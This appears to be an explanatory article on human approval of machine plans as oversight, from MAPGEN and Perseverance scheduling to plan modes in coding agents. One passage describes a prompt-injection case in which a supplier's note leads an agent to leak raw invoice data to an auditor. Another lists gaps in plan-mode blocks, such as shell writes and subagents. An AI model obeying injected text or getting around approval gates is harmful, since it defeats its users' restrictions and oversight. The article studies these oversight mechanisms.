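# Mixed-initiative planning and human approval of machine plans as a form of oversight

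## What is plan approval, and what does the approver see?

Plan approval is a way of supervising a machine that acts on someone's behalf. The machine proposes a plan, a person reviews it, and no part of it happens until that person accepts it. NASA staff worked this way with MAPGEN, software that helped plan each day's activities for the two rovers that landed on Mars in 2004. As of 2026, some AI agents that write code and manage files have a similar mode. Plan approval draws on older research into mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a machine both contribute to a plan and either may take the next step.

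The planner is the system that produces the plan, and the executor is the system that carries it out. They are often two parts of one program. The approver is the person who may accept, edit or veto the plan before the executor carries it out.

### A plan, step by step

Automated planning has an exact definition of a plan. Its simplest branch, classical planning, describes the world at any moment by a state, which is a list of the facts that hold. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that somebody wants to hold at the end. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of research on using language models to write planning problems, defines a plan as a sequence of actions that starts from the initial state and reaches the goal, with each action's preconditions holding when its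 turn comes. In symbols, let $s_0$ be the initial state and $T(s, a)$ the state that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$. The sequence $a_1, \dots, a_n$ produces the states $s_i = T(s_{i-1}, a_i)$. It is a plan if the preconditions of each $a_i$ hold in $s_{i-1}$ and every fact in the goal holds in $s_n$.

Suppose an agent must move an archive, a folder of old records, to a new disk. At the start, the folder is on the old disk and the new disk has room for it. The goal is to have a checked copy on the new disk and the old disk clear. The agent can reach this goal in four actions.

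| Step | What must hold before it | What holds after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compress the archive | The originals are on the old disk | A compressed file is on the old disk, and its checksum is on record |
| 2. Copy the file | The compressed file is on the old disk, and the new disk has room | A copy is on the new disk |
| 3. Check the copy | The copy is on the new disk, and the checksum is on record | The copy has passed the check |
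| 4. Delete the originals | The originals are on the old disk, and the copy has passed the check | The old disk is clear |

A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, so a damaged copy almost always has a different checksum. Step 4 removes both the compressed file and the folder it came from.

If the description of these actions omits one precondition, so that deletion requires only that the originals exist, a second sequence also meets the definition: compress, copy, delete, check. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains that classical planning assumes a discrete, deterministic and fully observable world. In a deterministic world copying never fails, so the order of the last two steps makes no difference. On a real disk the copy may be corrupt, and the check would then reveal this only after the only good version had been deleted.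 The faulty description gives a planner no basis for choosing between the two orders, but a person who has once lost files may well notice the problem. A computer can therefore verify that a plan reaches the goal according to the task description, but a person still has to judge whether the description is right and whether the goal is the one people want.

A plan can be a fixed list of steps, but it can also leave the order open where it does not matter, or include conditions such as "if the check fails, copy again, and stop after the third failure." In each case, the planner works out the plan before the executor does anything.

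### What exists before anything happens

This kind of planner produces a plan that a person can read before anything touches the disks. The approver can follow the predicted states from row to row, check where the only good copy of the records will be after step 3, and move a step without having to undo anything.

Many systems don't produce a plan to approve. They follow a policy, which is a rule that picks an action from the current state. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) describes the difference in terms from control engineering, calling a classical plan open-loop because its sequence of actions is settled in advance, and a policy closed-loop because it selects each action based on the state it has reached. A policy for the archive could be short enough to write on a card, but the policy of an agent built on a language model is encoded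 in billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a rule. Unless the agent also writes out a plan, its supervisor doesn't learn of the deletion until the agent reaches that step.

Closed-loop control has an advantage, though, because conditions can change after a plan is approved. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that no authorisation given at the start can be complete, since new sub-goals emerge during the work and outside conditions change. Suppose another program fills the new disk between the approval and step 2. The approved plan can't continue. If the agent deletes something else to make room, it is following a new plan that nobody has approved. Under plan approval as defined here, the agent would have to stop and submit the new plan first.

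A plan can also be easy to read and still hard to judge. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all temporary files in a project directory. Whether that is safe depends on how the project is organised and how its owner works, neither of which is in the instruction. The same problem arises with step 4, "Delete the originals". An approver who remembers that the accounts department still opens those files every Friday will read that step differently from one who does not.

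### Inspecting, editing, vetoing

An approver who can only inspect a plan cannot stop it. A veto stops the plan without giving the planner a reason. An edit changes the plan, for instance by adding a second check before a deletion or by removing the deletion. Agent platforms now offer these powers as standard features. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each call that an agent makes to an outside tool. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers plain confirmation and, separately, a "return of control", in which the person changes the details of an action or adds context before it runs.

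Editing a plan is harder than editing a text because the steps depend on one another. If an approver deletes step 3 to save time but step 4 needs its result, the planner must either refuse the edit or repair the plan, and the approver has not yet seen the repaired plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes two ways of handling changes. The user can add, delete or rewrite steps in the agent's draft directly, or can say what should be different and have the agent generate a new plan. With the second method, the user must then read the new plan to check that it reflects the request.

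### Approving a plan, approving an action, watching

Under plan approval, the approver makes one decision before the first step, while under action approval they decide on individual actions as they come up, either all of them or those that some rule marks as risky. Action approval is more common. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026. It interrupts the approver much more often, and they say one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts. But the approver has more recent information for each decision. When the prompt for step 4 appears, the check has already run and the approver can know its result, whereas someone who approved the whole plan an hour earlier knew only that a check was coming.

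Action approval hides how the steps relate to each other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Midway through the task, hostile instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The rules permit the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this action gives the approver no reason to refuse.

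To measure the effect, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the pending action approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests. Approvals fell to 52 when the screen showed the exact details of the action, and to 39, still nearly a third, when it also showed the user's original restriction and a log of all earlier steps. Approvals of harmless requests fell only from 110 to 105, so a general rise in suspicion does not account for the drop. The restriction and the log were added together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

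Plan approval would not necessarily have done better in the auditor's case. A plan drawn up at the start would have read "put the totals in a report and send it", and a sensible person would have approved it. The harm came from a departure from the plan, and advance approval protects against departures only if something holds the executor to the approved plan.

In another arrangement, the agent acts without asking for approval while a person watches and may interrupt. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* gives the usual names for the two arrangements. A system with a human in the loop does what the human tells it to, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself and the human may override it. People drift from the first towards the second as they gain experience. Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, which Digital Watch reported in *AI agent autonomy rises as users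 gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), found that experienced users of that coding agent more often let actions through automatically and also interrupted more often. Giving up prior approval may be reasonable for work that is slow or easy to undo. Someone watching the archive move has plenty of time to stop the copying, but perhaps only a second to stop the deletion.

Designers can mix these arrangements within one system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, lists review after the fact and escalation. In review after the fact, a person inspects results before they become final. In escalation, the agent runs freely until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Under an escalation rule for the archive, the agent might run the first three steps and ask for approval only before the fourth.

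### Levels of automation, consent and exception

The standard scale for such arrangements has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on underwater robots, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. At level 1 the human does all the deciding. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one; at all three levels the human can ignore it. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it. From level 7 upwards it does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in what it reports afterwards. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

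Plan approval and action approval are both at level 5. The scale doesn't account for how much is approved at once, although a person who approves a thirty-step plan leaves the machine alone for far longer than one who approves thirty actions one at a time. Watching with a right to interrupt is at level 6 if the system announces each action early enough for the person to stop it, and closer to level 7 if the system announces each action only as it carries it out.

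Newer scales for AI agents descend from this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the agents that companies build for their own use, traces them back to 1978 and adopts the five roles that Feng and colleagues give the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The label "approver" can mislead, because this user hears from the agent only in specified risky situations, which is selective action approval. The collaborator and the consultant read a plan before work begins. Feng and colleagues also treat the level as a design decision separate from ability, so a designer can require even a highly capable agent to ask before every action.

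Aviation has plainer terms for the step from level 5 to level 6. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot agrees. The Airbus A320 does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the pilot objects. If the archive's owner is away from the desk and doesn't respond, the move waits under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception.

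Olson and Sarter, in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots and found a strong preference for consent. The reason pilots gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards exception for less critical tasks, and under high time pressure and heavy workload. The shift for less critical tasks is easy to defend, but the shift under pressure and workload is more worrying because a busy pilot has less attention to spare for noticing that something needs an objection. These are stated preferences, and a survey cannot show which method leads to fewer accidents.

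### What approval is for

The most obvious purpose of plan approval is to stop bad plans. The value of doing this depends on both the odds and the stakes, and the usual measure is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. A plan with a 90% chance of saving 10 hours of work and a 10% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 4 hours (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). A veto neither saves nor loses time, so an approver who cannot tell the good cases from the bad does best, on average, to accept. An approver who recognised and vetoed every bad case would raise the average to 9 hours, so the review would save an average of 5 hours, minus the time it takes.

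Approval also gives the planner information about what people want. In *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues considered it infeasible to encode everything that made one rover plan better than another, and the people who built and criticised the plans supplied the rest. When the archive's owner strikes out the deletion, the planner has evidence of a preference that its goal left out. The edit alone does not show whether the owner distrusts the new disk or wants to keep the old files for another month.

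Approval also assigns responsibility, since an accepted plan with a name and a time on it establishes who answers for the result. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an essay on air traffic management, Dekker recalls an argument by the former NASA researcher Charlie Billings that nobody can hold controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority. A right of veto seems to give approvers that authority, but only nominally if they have no means of judging the plan. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. An approver who clicks through plans unread has such a job. If one of those plans puts the deletion before the check, the files will be lost and the record will show only who was responsible.

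## How did the first mixed-initiative planners divide the work?

An approver who first sees a plan when it is complete has to work out what it does and why before judging it. Users of the early mixed-initiative planners had less to work out because they had helped build the plan. In 1996, Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott argued for sharing the work because people are better at deciding what the task is, gathering the relevant facts and estimating uncertain quantities, while computers are better at searching through many possible plans and keeping track of constraints that affect one another.

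Researchers at the University of Rochester tried mixed-initiative planning in conversation. Their TRAINS-95 program helped a manager route trains on a simple map, and more than 100 people used it to solve problems at conferences. It made little use of conventional planning software, and its developers found it hard to see where such software would fit into a conversation. In its successor, TRIPS, the user spoke to the program and worked with graphical displays. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Planning*, Allen and Ferguson describe a prototype that let people build a plan piece by piece, and report that untrained users planned a simple evacuation with it.

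Karen Myers's "advisable" planners, at the research institute SRI International, let the user describe the desired plan in general terms, for example which methods to prefer or which resources to avoid. The software then searched for a plan that followed this advice. *PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) went further by letting the user sketch an outline, which the software helped turn into a complete plan. Users could also start from templates of standard procedures and past cases.

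In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces that addressed when a program should act by itself. He drew on an assistant that read incoming email and estimated the probability $p$ that the reader wanted to arrange a meeting. Suppose opening the calendar saves the reader two minutes if she wants a meeting and wastes three if she doesn't, while asking her first saves a minute and a half or wastes half a minute. On average, acting saves $2p - 3(1-p)$ minutes and asking saves $1.5p - 0.5(1-p)$. The assistant should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and about 0.83, and act without asking when it is higher. The reader can still dismiss or correct the result, but the program decides whether to consult her, a choice that plan approval doesn't leave to the program.

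### A new plan every Martian day

MAPGEN brought mixed-initiative planning into the daily operation of expensive hardware, NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, in *MAPGEN*, call it the first AI-based planning tool to operate a rover on another planet. The rovers ran on solar power, and staff on Earth sent each of them new commands every sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

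The cycle left 19.5 hours for all the work on the ground. Staff first analysed the previous sol's data to determine the rover's state and surroundings. The scientists then chose their observations. They knew only roughly how much power and time would be available, so managers encouraged them to request more than the rover could do, to avoid wasting any. A staff member called the Tactical Activity Planner, or TAP, combined these requests with the engineers' needs and used MAPGEN to produce a detailed schedule that obeyed the flight rules for operating the rover safely. The requests never all fitted, so much of the TAP's job was deciding what to leave out. Once staff had approved the schedule at a meeting, engineers translated it into low-level commands, checked them and sent them to Mars.

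MAPGEN joined two older programs. APGEN, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), let people edit a plan on a timeline and flagged broken rules but couldn't help fix them. EUROPA, from NASA's Ames Research Center, could reason about the constraints. Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues explain the difference in *MAPGEN Planner* with the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. With APGEN alone, a user could schedule the picture at any time and would learn of a mistake afterwards. With EUROPA running behind the display, the picture stopped at the edge of that interval when the user tried to drag it further.

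### How EUROPA kept a plan consistent

EUROPA treated the start and end of each activity as variables and linked them by constraints. When every constraint sets a minimum or maximum gap between two times, the result is a simple temporal network. Here is a small invented example. The rover must heat a camera, take a picture and then drive. Let $h$, $p$ and $d$ be the start times of the heating, the picture and the drive, in minutes after 10:00:

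$$h \ge -20, \quad 25 \le p - h \le 35, \quad 10 \le p \le 30, \quad d - p \ge 5, \quad d \le 25$$

The rover wakes at 9:40, so it can't start heating the camera earlier. Heating takes 25 minutes, and the camera then stays warm for another 10. The picture takes five minutes and must be taken within the window given in Ai-Chang and colleagues' example. The drive must start by 10:25.

Each constraint can narrow the times the others allow. The drive must start by 10:25 and at least five minutes after the picture, so the picture must start by 10:20, even though nobody set that deadline. Heating must begin at least 25 minutes before the picture, so by 9:55 at the latest.

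| Activity | Start times that the rules give directly | Start times left after combining them |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | From 9:40 | 9:40 to 9:55 |
| Picture | 10:10 to 10:30 | 10:10 to 10:20 |
| Drive | Until 10:25 | 10:15 to 10:25 |

Each time in the last column belongs to at least one complete schedule that works, but not every combination of times does, since a picture at 10:20 rules out a drive at 10:15. A program can build a working schedule by fixing one time, narrowing the remaining windows, and repeating until every time is fixed, without having to undo an earlier choice. Standard algorithms compute these windows quickly even for large networks, which matters because users expect the display to update as they drag activities around the screen.

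MAPGEN kept the full set of possible schedules in memory and displayed one of them. Suppose the display shows heating at 9:45, the picture at 10:10 and the drive at 10:15, and the TAP drags the picture to 10:18. MAPGEN's developers called this a constrained move, because the picture could not go later than 10:20. Once the TAP let go, the program adjusted whatever depended on the picture. In this example, heating can stay at 9:45, but the drive has to move to 10:23 or later.

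This restraint was deliberate. MAPGEN kept a reference schedule, updated as the plan changed, and looked for the valid plan closest to it. Bresina and colleagues call this method minimal perturbation. The reference schedule didn't have to be valid, so a TAP could sketch a day roughly and have the software turn the sketch into a plan the rover could carry out. The method also helps someone who must later defend the plan. If an edit to one activity had rearranged twenty others, the TAP would have had to study the plan again after every change.

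Simple temporal networks cannot express "either this first or that first". A flight rule may forbid the rover to move its arm while driving, for example, which either order would satisfy. The software had to pick one order and then treated it like any other constraint. In an ordinary constrained move, dragging one activity towards the other pushed the other along in front of it. If the TAP wanted to swap them, a "super-move" temporarily lifted the chosen order. In a draft of their paper, Bresina and colleagues add that this was a small act of replanning, in which the program removed the activity and then searched for a valid plan that put it as close as possible to where the TAP had dropped it. If the program found none, the plan stayed as it was.

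### Three ways to ask for a plan

MAPGEN enforced constraints in the background all the time, but it built or extended a plan only on the TAP's command, and the TAP could choose how much of the planning to hand over. The system didn't prompt its users for help.

With "plan all", the software tried to fit as many of the requested observations as possible into the sol by itself. With "plan selected goals", the TAP picked a few requests from the "hopper", a list of those not yet in the plan, and the software fitted them around the activities already planned. With "place selected goals", the TAP chose one activity and an approximate time, and the software searched for a valid plan that put the activity as close to that time as possible.

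The search had to return control to the TAP quickly, so it couldn't try every possibility. The software limited its effort on each activity according to the activity's priority. If it reached the limit without finding a place for the activity, it left the activity out. An observation could therefore be missing from a plan that had room for it. The finished plan didn't show whether the software had established that a missing observation wouldn't fit or had stopped searching before it found a place.

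### The approval meeting

Before engineers could turn a plan into commands, the TAP had to present it at an activity plan approval meeting. Scientists and mission specialists criticised it there and could accept it, sometimes after small changes. The TAP had to understand the plan, defend it and sign off on its validity. People therefore checked the software's plan twice before it reached the rover, first the TAP, who expected hard questions from colleagues a few hours later, and then those colleagues at the meeting.

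The meeting largely explains how TAPs used the three operations. "Plan all" gave nearly the best plans possible, judged by the number of observations, but Bresina and colleagues report that TAPs rarely used it, for two reasons. Its plans tended to lack a structure that people could grasp intuitively, which made them hard to explain at the meeting. They also often did badly on criteria that nobody had put into the software, such as which cuts the scientists would mind least, how the rover's power use should vary over the day, or how hard the plan would be to turn into commands.

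TAPs preferred to use "plan selected goals" on a few requests at a time. Bresina and colleagues report that repeating this led to a plan much like the one "plan all" would have produced, but that users found it more intuitive, partly because they could understand and adjust each stage before going on to the next. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any moment, which is useful when a planet's position sets the deadline.

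This account comes from the developers, who don't separate the two reasons or give figures for how often TAPs used each operation. A better description of users' unstated preferences might have fixed "plan all" if it failed mainly because its plans ignored them, but would not have been enough if the trouble was that nobody could follow a plan they hadn't helped to build. Early user tests favour the second explanation, at least in part, because TAPs found a plan that the software had built in one go too difficult to analyse in the time they had. Any arrangement in which the approver receives only a finished plan has this problem. MAPGEN's users could avoid it because the work was divisible and they were experts who had much of a working day to spend on a single plan.

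Ai-Chang and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the tool let engineers build more complex plans that achieved more science in less time. They too were describing their own system and gave no measurements, but the mission relied on it every day.

### Explanations with hundreds of constraints

TAPs often wanted to know why the software couldn't do something, such as fit in one more picture or move a drive past a certain point. Before the landing, Ai-Chang and colleagues had listed explanations of planning failures among the features still to add. Afterwards, Bresina and colleagues called the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the mission.

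MAPGEN could give a limited kind of explanation by displaying a minimal nogood, a set of constraints that can't all be met but could be if any one were dropped. Suppose that, in the example above, a change in the radio schedule means the drive must start by 10:10. The picture can't start before 10:10 and takes five minutes, so the drive can't start before 10:15. The picture's earliest start, its length and the drive's new deadline form a minimal nogood. TAPs found nogoods useful when editing the constraints themselves, but during plan building only the developers looked at them, to debug the program.

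Nogoods from real plans could contain hundreds of constraints, partly because of how a TAP and the software built a plan together. The software had ordered earlier activities before it knew what would come later, and a new activity brought constraints that clashed with that order. A single observation might also consist of many small steps, and if its total length contributed to the conflict, the nogood listed every step that added up to that length. A person with a deadline can't use a list like this, even though it is correct and complete and contains no superfluous constraints.

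The team worked on making nogoods shorter. First they replaced the steps of an activity with a single statement of its duration wherever only the duration mattered. Then they merged runs of activity durations and scientists' requirements, which the TAP should already know, into single items, so that the software's own ordering choices stood out. On examples from the mission, the two steps together usually made a nogood about ten times shorter, which would still leave 30 items out of 300. The remaining items could also run through distant parts of the plan, from one arbitrary ordering choice to another, so the team considered summarising each such stretch in a sentence about its two ends. Because a summary might also be confusing, they proposed letting the TAP expand any item to see its contents.

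Bresina and colleagues measured how much shorter the nogoods became but did not test whether TAPs understood them better. Length may be the wrong thing to reduce, since an expert needs to hear only what she doesn't already know. Model reconciliation, a later method, finds and corrects the approver's mistaken beliefs about the task. Choosing which conflict to show was also a problem. A plan can contain several at once, and the number of nogoods can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so looking for the easiest one to explain could take too long.

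TAPs also wanted to tell the software which of the allowed timings they preferred. They could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, or restrict a measurement to the hours between 10:00 and 15:00. But they couldn't ask for the widest possible spacing between the images or say that noon was the best time for the measurement. The team extended its tools so that users could state such preferences. Other researchers have tried to learn preferences from the edits that people make.

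The method of combining stated preferences affects the plan. If one plan satisfies two scientists' wishes at 90% and 30% and another satisfies both at 55%, adding the scores favours the first plan, while judging each plan by its lower score favours the second. On the rover mission, people had been settling such trade-offs by argument. Several other features on the users' wish list would have helped with those arguments. TAPs wanted to freeze part of a plan while the software changed the rest, to work temporarily with a plan that broke a rule, and to ask what they would have to give up to drive further.

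### Perseverance: approving limits instead of times

For the next rover, Curiosity, planners went back to building schedules by hand. They also allowed generous margins. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) cites figures showing that activities took on average 28% less time than predicted. When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle until the next fixed start time. Perseverance landed in February 2021, and by March a program on Earth called Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating every day, according to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021).

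People still decide what the rover should do. In *COCPIT*, Deliz, Connell and colleagues describe a shared web page where scientists and engineers in North America and Europe edit one plan at the same time and see each other's changes take effect immediately. When they have finished, a senior user can lock the plan to prevent accidental changes after the final review. The lock isn't a strong barrier, because users pick their own role from a menu and the mission trusts them to pick honestly.

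Copilot came with a companion tool, Crosscheck, that gives the kind of explanation MAPGEN's users had wanted. Copilot schedules activities in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. If an activity doesn't fit, Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in that order at which the activity fails. It does this by rerunning the scheduler with only the top half of the higher-priority activities, then with more or fewer depending on the result. It then lists the times that each constraint on the activity would permit. If every constraint permits some time, Crosscheck looks for pairs of constraints with no time in common, then groups of three, and so on. It might find, for example, that an activity has to follow a drive but its own time window closes before the drive ends.

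The number of combinations could in theory be huge, but in realistic plans Agrawal and colleagues never found a smallest conflicting set with more than three members. Comparing this with MAPGEN's hundreds overstates the improvement, because Crosscheck has less to explain. Copilot places activities in order of importance and doesn't move them afterwards, so Crosscheck can report that "the drive ends too late" without tracing why the drive is where it is. This simpler way of scheduling made the explanations simpler too, but it missed some schedules that a more thorough search would have found. In weekly test sessions, users could in most cases tell from Crosscheck's notes alone what they had to change. They still needed training in how Copilot works, especially the fact that it schedules by priority.

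Since October 2023 the rover has done the final scheduling itself. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, explain that staff used to send a list of exact times, with a drive starting at, say, 13:12:34. Now they send a file of limits: observe the surroundings at some point between 11:30 and 13:30, start the drive after that with the motors warm, and take pictures once the drive is over. Software on the rover picks the times and revises them as activities finish early or late. Deliz and colleagues, writing before the change, pointed out that nobody would be able to intervene in the final schedule before the rover carried it out.

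This is still plan approval, because staff accept the file before the rover acts on it. But they now approve a set of schedules, most of which no one will look at. By 25 September 2025, the rover had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols and run its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 28 times per approved plan (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

The mission team made up for this loss of detail in several ways. They tested the scheduler for about two years and then tried it on Mars, at first for half an hour with dummy activities and later for a whole sol. They simulate each plan before sending it, although the schedule on the rover can differ greatly from the simulated one. They also gave the software more freedom in stages. At first the rover could stretch, shrink or shift activities but had to keep them in order, and later it could also reorder them or add optional ones when it had power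 to spare (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). The team told the scientists that the software would adjust the timing but that they still controlled what the rover did and when it was allowed to do it. Connell and colleagues found that agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust was often harder than writing the software.

By January 2025 the mission had filed 159 incident reports, 25 of them connected with the new system. Staff caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover, and none forced a return to the old method. One scientist was delighted when a film of dust devils, an optional activity, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them. The approved limits permitted the earlier time, but no one had chosen it. If that time had been worse for the observation, the limits would still have permitted it unless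 someone had excluded it.

People may not be able to write down everything they want in advance, and a file of limits can convey only what they have put into words. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who operated Curiosity, six of whom also worked on Perseverance. They found that the intention behind a plan took shape gradually, over many exchanges between scientists and engineers, and that operators found it very hard to state. Some jobs consisted largely of translating between the two groups, and the missions had created several of these jobs only months after operations began. Ten interviews are a small sample, but MAPGEN's users also discovered what they wanted while they planned.

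### Routes planned by a language model

Human drivers plan the rover's drives separately, by studying images of the terrain and marking waypoints, fixed spots where the rover takes up its next instructions. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance instead followed waypoints from Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, and drove 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

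Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the drive was planned. JPL engineers gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. The model examined images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the result in the mission's command language. The engineers then ran the commands through their everyday simulator, which modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions and the hazards it might meet. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, pictures from the rover's own cameras, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that stretch more finely.

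The simulator and the human review protect against different errors. A simulation can show that the commands are valid and that the route is safe if the terrain matches the data. The drivers improved the route because they had better data. Sand is a serious hazard on Mars. Spirit, one of the two rovers that MAPGEN served, got stuck in it in 2009 and never drove again. Nobody has shown that the model's original route would have endangered Perseverance, and two short drives can't establish how often such a review would matter. Engineers estimate that planning with the model will take half as long. If the drivers spend less time drawing routes but as much time checking them, they will lose little. But they will be reviewing routes they did not draw, much as MAPGEN's users would have had to defend plans from "plan all".

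People also kept control of parts of the drive. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that on 10 December human drivers set the first stretch, using the rover's own images of the ground ahead. For the rest, the rover's self-driving software could steer around obstacles between waypoints, but only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. The rover's track differed from the line through the model's waypoints. Afterwards the drivers could study an animation, described in JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, to see why the software had chosen one path over the others.

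## How do today's AI agents submit plans, and do they keep to them?

When Perseverance's drivers approved Claude's route, they approved the commands that went to the rover. People who use Claude models to write software usually approve a page of prose, which is less precise. They can edit or reject this plan before the agent changes any files, but once they accept it, little prevents the agent from departing from it.

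### Plan modes in coding agents

Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent may study a project but should not change it until the user accepts a plan. Anthropic gives a sample plan for a website where customers can check the status of their claims. The plan lists the three files that will change and the order of work: add a source of status data behind the existing login, build a panel that displays it, and link the panel from the site's menu. It lists the claims system's limit of 50 requests a second under "Risks". Under "Proof", it lists a test that covers the four states a claim can be in and a screenshot that must match the approved design. A plan this specific lets a reviewer quickly spot some departures, such as a change to a fourth file.

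In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, tell the agent what to change, or approve the plan. The agent starts editing as soon as the user approves. Until then, the program blocks its edits, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The key combination that normally leaves plan mode approves the plan when the approval prompt is open, so a user could approve a plan by mistake.

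When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose what the agent may do without asking. They can let it continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews its actions, or review each edit themselves. The second model checks for actions that go beyond the user's request, reach unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. An edit can pass these checks and still depart from the plan. A user who reviews each edit may notice the departure if they remember the plan.

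xAI's *Plan Mode* (July 2026) describes a similar review screen, where the user can comment on single lines, request changes or approve. The screen appears even for users who have chosen to approve everything else automatically. Before approval, the program rejects the agent's attempts to use its editing tools on any file except the plan. This comes close to an enforced gate, an approval step that the planner has no means to skip, but xAI lists two gaps. The agent can still write to files through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and the block doesn't extend to subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of its work. A user who confirms every shell command would see such a write coming, but one who approves them automatically would not.

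Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, places more emphasis on asking questions. According to OpenAI's *Best practices*, its plan mode gathers information about the project, asks the user to clarify the request and builds a plan before writing code. All these plan modes are optional. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, and xAI advises skipping the plan for obvious bug fixes and other changes that can be made in only one way.

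### Writing the plan together

Agents that search the web and write reports have also let users influence the plan. Google's Deep Research showed its plan before starting and revised it if the user gave feedback, while OpenAI's Deep Research asked clarifying questions first. The agent wrote the plan in both products, but two research prototypes gave the user a larger part in planning.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. A coordinating program, the Orchestrator, asks the user a question if the task is unclear, then drafts a list of steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the list directly, send comments or ask for a new draft. Nothing runs until the user presses "Accept" or types the word. For example, if the plan is to look for a laptop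 charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only the manufacturer sells it can correct the step before the agent wastes any time.

As Magentic-UI works, its Orchestrator repeatedly assesses progress. If it finds that the plan no longer fits, it drafts a new one and submits it to the user for approval. Renewed approval therefore depends on a language model detecting that a new plan is needed. A separate guard prompts the user about single actions that are hard to undo, such as uploading a file.

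Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Cocoa* against separating planning from execution, because researchers often learn what to do next from the result of the last step. Cocoa puts an editable plan in the researcher's document. The user chooses one of several proposed plans, then adds, deletes or rewrites steps and assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. The agent starts when the user runs the plan, either all at once or one step at a time, and stops at any step assigned to the user. The user can correct a step's output, such as a list of papers, and change the remaining steps before continuing.

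If an edit makes later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them with new ones. A user who then presses "run all" without rereading the plan accepts steps they haven't seen.

Sixteen researchers who tried Cocoa found it easier to steer than a chat program built on the same agent, and no harder to use. The chat program had no editable plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from editing the plan in advance and how much from changing it during execution. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been useful to also test a version whose plan could be edited only before execution.

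### Plans that software can check

Magentic-UI's developers chose prose for its plans because people can read and edit it easily. A plan written as a computer program could express anything, but fewer users would understand it. The drawback of prose is that software can't reliably identify a step's preconditions or check whether they hold.

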